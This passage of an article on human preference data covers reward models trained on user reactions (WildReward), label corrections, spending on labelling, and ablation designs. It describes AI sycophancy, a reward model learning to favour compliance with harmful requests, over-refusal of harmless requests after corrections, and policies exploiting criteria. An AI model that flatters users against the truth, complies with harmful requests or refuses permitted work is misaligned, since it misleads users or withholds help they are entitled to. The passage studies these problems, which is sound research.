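| JudgeBench | 61.1 | 66.0 | 70.2 |

WildReward trailed on five of the seven tests, by a wide margin on two. Its clearest success was on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can choose the factual answer regardless of length and style. Peng and colleagues suggest that users often complain about long answers that are wrong. A paid labeller comparing two answers to somebody else's question may be less likely to notice the errors.

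With the same number of examples, reward models also did better when trained on reactions from ten times as many users. A large user base therefore has an advantage over a team of 40 contractors, although it can't remove a bias that most users share.

The researchers then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with DPO on 20,000 prompts. When WildReward ranked fresh answers throughout training, Llama's average on six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 with a conventional reward model. When the researchers collected all the answers before training began, the average reached only 58.6. They did not try reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show how well WildReward would withstand longer and harder optimisation.

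### When users are pleased for the wrong reasons

Users sometimes react badly to a good answer. Someone who asks for dangerous instructions may complain when the model refuses, and a reward model trained to treat that complaint as a sign of a bad answer learns to give refusals low scores.

Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to look for such complaints and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the final dataset. On sensitive requests in RM-Bench, the 4-billion-parameter model preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time with the corrections and 28.5% without them. A policy trained against the uncorrected version would have had a strong incentive to comply with harmful requests.

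The corrections made the reward model favour refusing more harmless requests, a drawback that gets less attention in the paper. With a few hundred labels, the share of harmless cases in which it preferred a helpful answer to a refusal fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. The corrections also replaced the users' judgement with that of a language model, gpt-oss-120b, which decided which refusals were justified.

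A user can also be wrong about facts. If a model gives the right date for a battle and the user insists on a wrong one, the user's reply looks like a correction. The researchers' check covered only refusals, so it would miss this. Training on enough such replies could make the model sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters users at the expense of the truth. Lambert says sycophancy often reflects human biases that developers don't think to mention in their instructions to labellers.

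He also asks whether the person who writes a prompt should be the one who judges the answers, a question inspired by John Schulman, one of the researchers behind the 2022 overoptimization experiment. Having someone else judge might reduce sycophancy, since that person has less reason to enjoy seeing the prompt writer's opinions confirmed. When the feedback comes from users' reactions, the same person always does both. WildReward's good results on factual tests suggest that users' replies still carry useful information about accuracy, but those tests don't measure what happens when a policy learns to seek approval.

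### Does rising spending show that people are needed?

Developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars on human input, and that spending is rising, so they probably consider it useful. This does not show that models would stop improving without it.

Human data may be worth buying even when it isn't necessary. Suppose $10 million of expert work gets a new model ready a month early, and the extra month is worth $15 million to the developer. Buying the data makes sense even if the developer could reach the same quality a month later using only AI feedback.

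Spending can also rise because each additional label helps less. In Aouad and colleagues' formula, a developer needs about ten times as many labels for each further gain of roughly half a standard deviation. To keep improving at the same pace by buying labels, a company would have to spend more and more, and would eventually do better to look for another method.

The totals are even harder to interpret because what developers buy has changed. A developer that switched from a million quick comparisons at $1 each to 5,000 expert tasks at $400 each would double its spending, from $1 million to $2 million, while buying 99.5% fewer items. The increase would be evidence that it still needs people, but not that it needs more preference labels. These prices are illustrative, since the revenue figures don't separate labels from tasks and environments.

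Some of the money spent on preference data is wasted. Lambert describes a typical contract as lasting about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Developers discard more of the early batches because of poor quality, and hope to see their model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Inexperienced teams may see no improvement. He thinks millions of dollars' worth of this data probably never reaches a final model.

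Model developers have become more careful about buying data. 硅星人 reports that they now calculate the return on what they buy and have blacklisted suppliers whose data was disorganised. They also run ablations, which involve training a model with and without a particular ingredient. The results would be far better evidence of whether developers need human data than the suppliers' revenue is, but they are private to the companies that paid for them.

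### What an ablation could settle

An informative ablation would cover all of a model's post-training. The developer could run that training once with human preference labels, once without them, and once with labels from a language model that cost the same as the human ones. The developer could then compare the finished models using automatic tests and ratings from people who had supplied none of the labels.

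If only the first of the three models kept improving, and extra computation or AI feedback didn't help the other two catch up, human labels would look indispensable. If the other two caught up but cost more to train, the labels would have been worth buying but replaceable. Repeating the test without expert-written tasks would show whether developers now needed people to write tasks rather than provide labels. The judges in all three runs should have learned from the same human data. Otherwise, the developer might be measuring differences in what the judges learned from people.

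*Writer-R1* (2026) replaced human-curated writing criteria with criteria from a 4-billion-parameter model, which had learned from 19,000 rubrics written by a larger model. Three DeepSeek models revised their writing using each set of criteria. The first had the same overall score with both sets, 0.803. The other two scored slightly higher with the model-written criteria, at 0.846 against 0.824 and 0.864 against 0.838, although the last scored lower on length. So people weren't needed to write criteria for each new request, at least for revising writing. The experiment doesn't show whether a model could train against these criteria for long without exploiting them.

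*EnGRICH* (2026) instead added a limited number of human critiques to the training of a generative reward model. The critiques improved both the model's accuracy and its reasons. To test the reasons separately from the choices, the researchers measured how closely each judge's reasons matched people's on examples where every judge in the comparison had picked the right answer. The result suggests that a person's explanation can add information that a choice between two answers does not. Such explanations could help with the problem in Raychev and colleagues' experiment, where reasoning judges may have learned arguments that failed on new stories.

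Outsiders can now try larger tests because K2-Horizon's developers released 380 checkpoints from different stages of training, their training code, and the pipelines for regenerating the later training data. Post-training took 3.6 days for the smallest model (0.9 billion parameters) and 13.3 days for the largest. The overview mentions no human preference labels, so the more useful experiment might be to add some and see what improves. A result on the smallest model might not hold for the largest, but researchers could repeat the experiment on the sizes in between.
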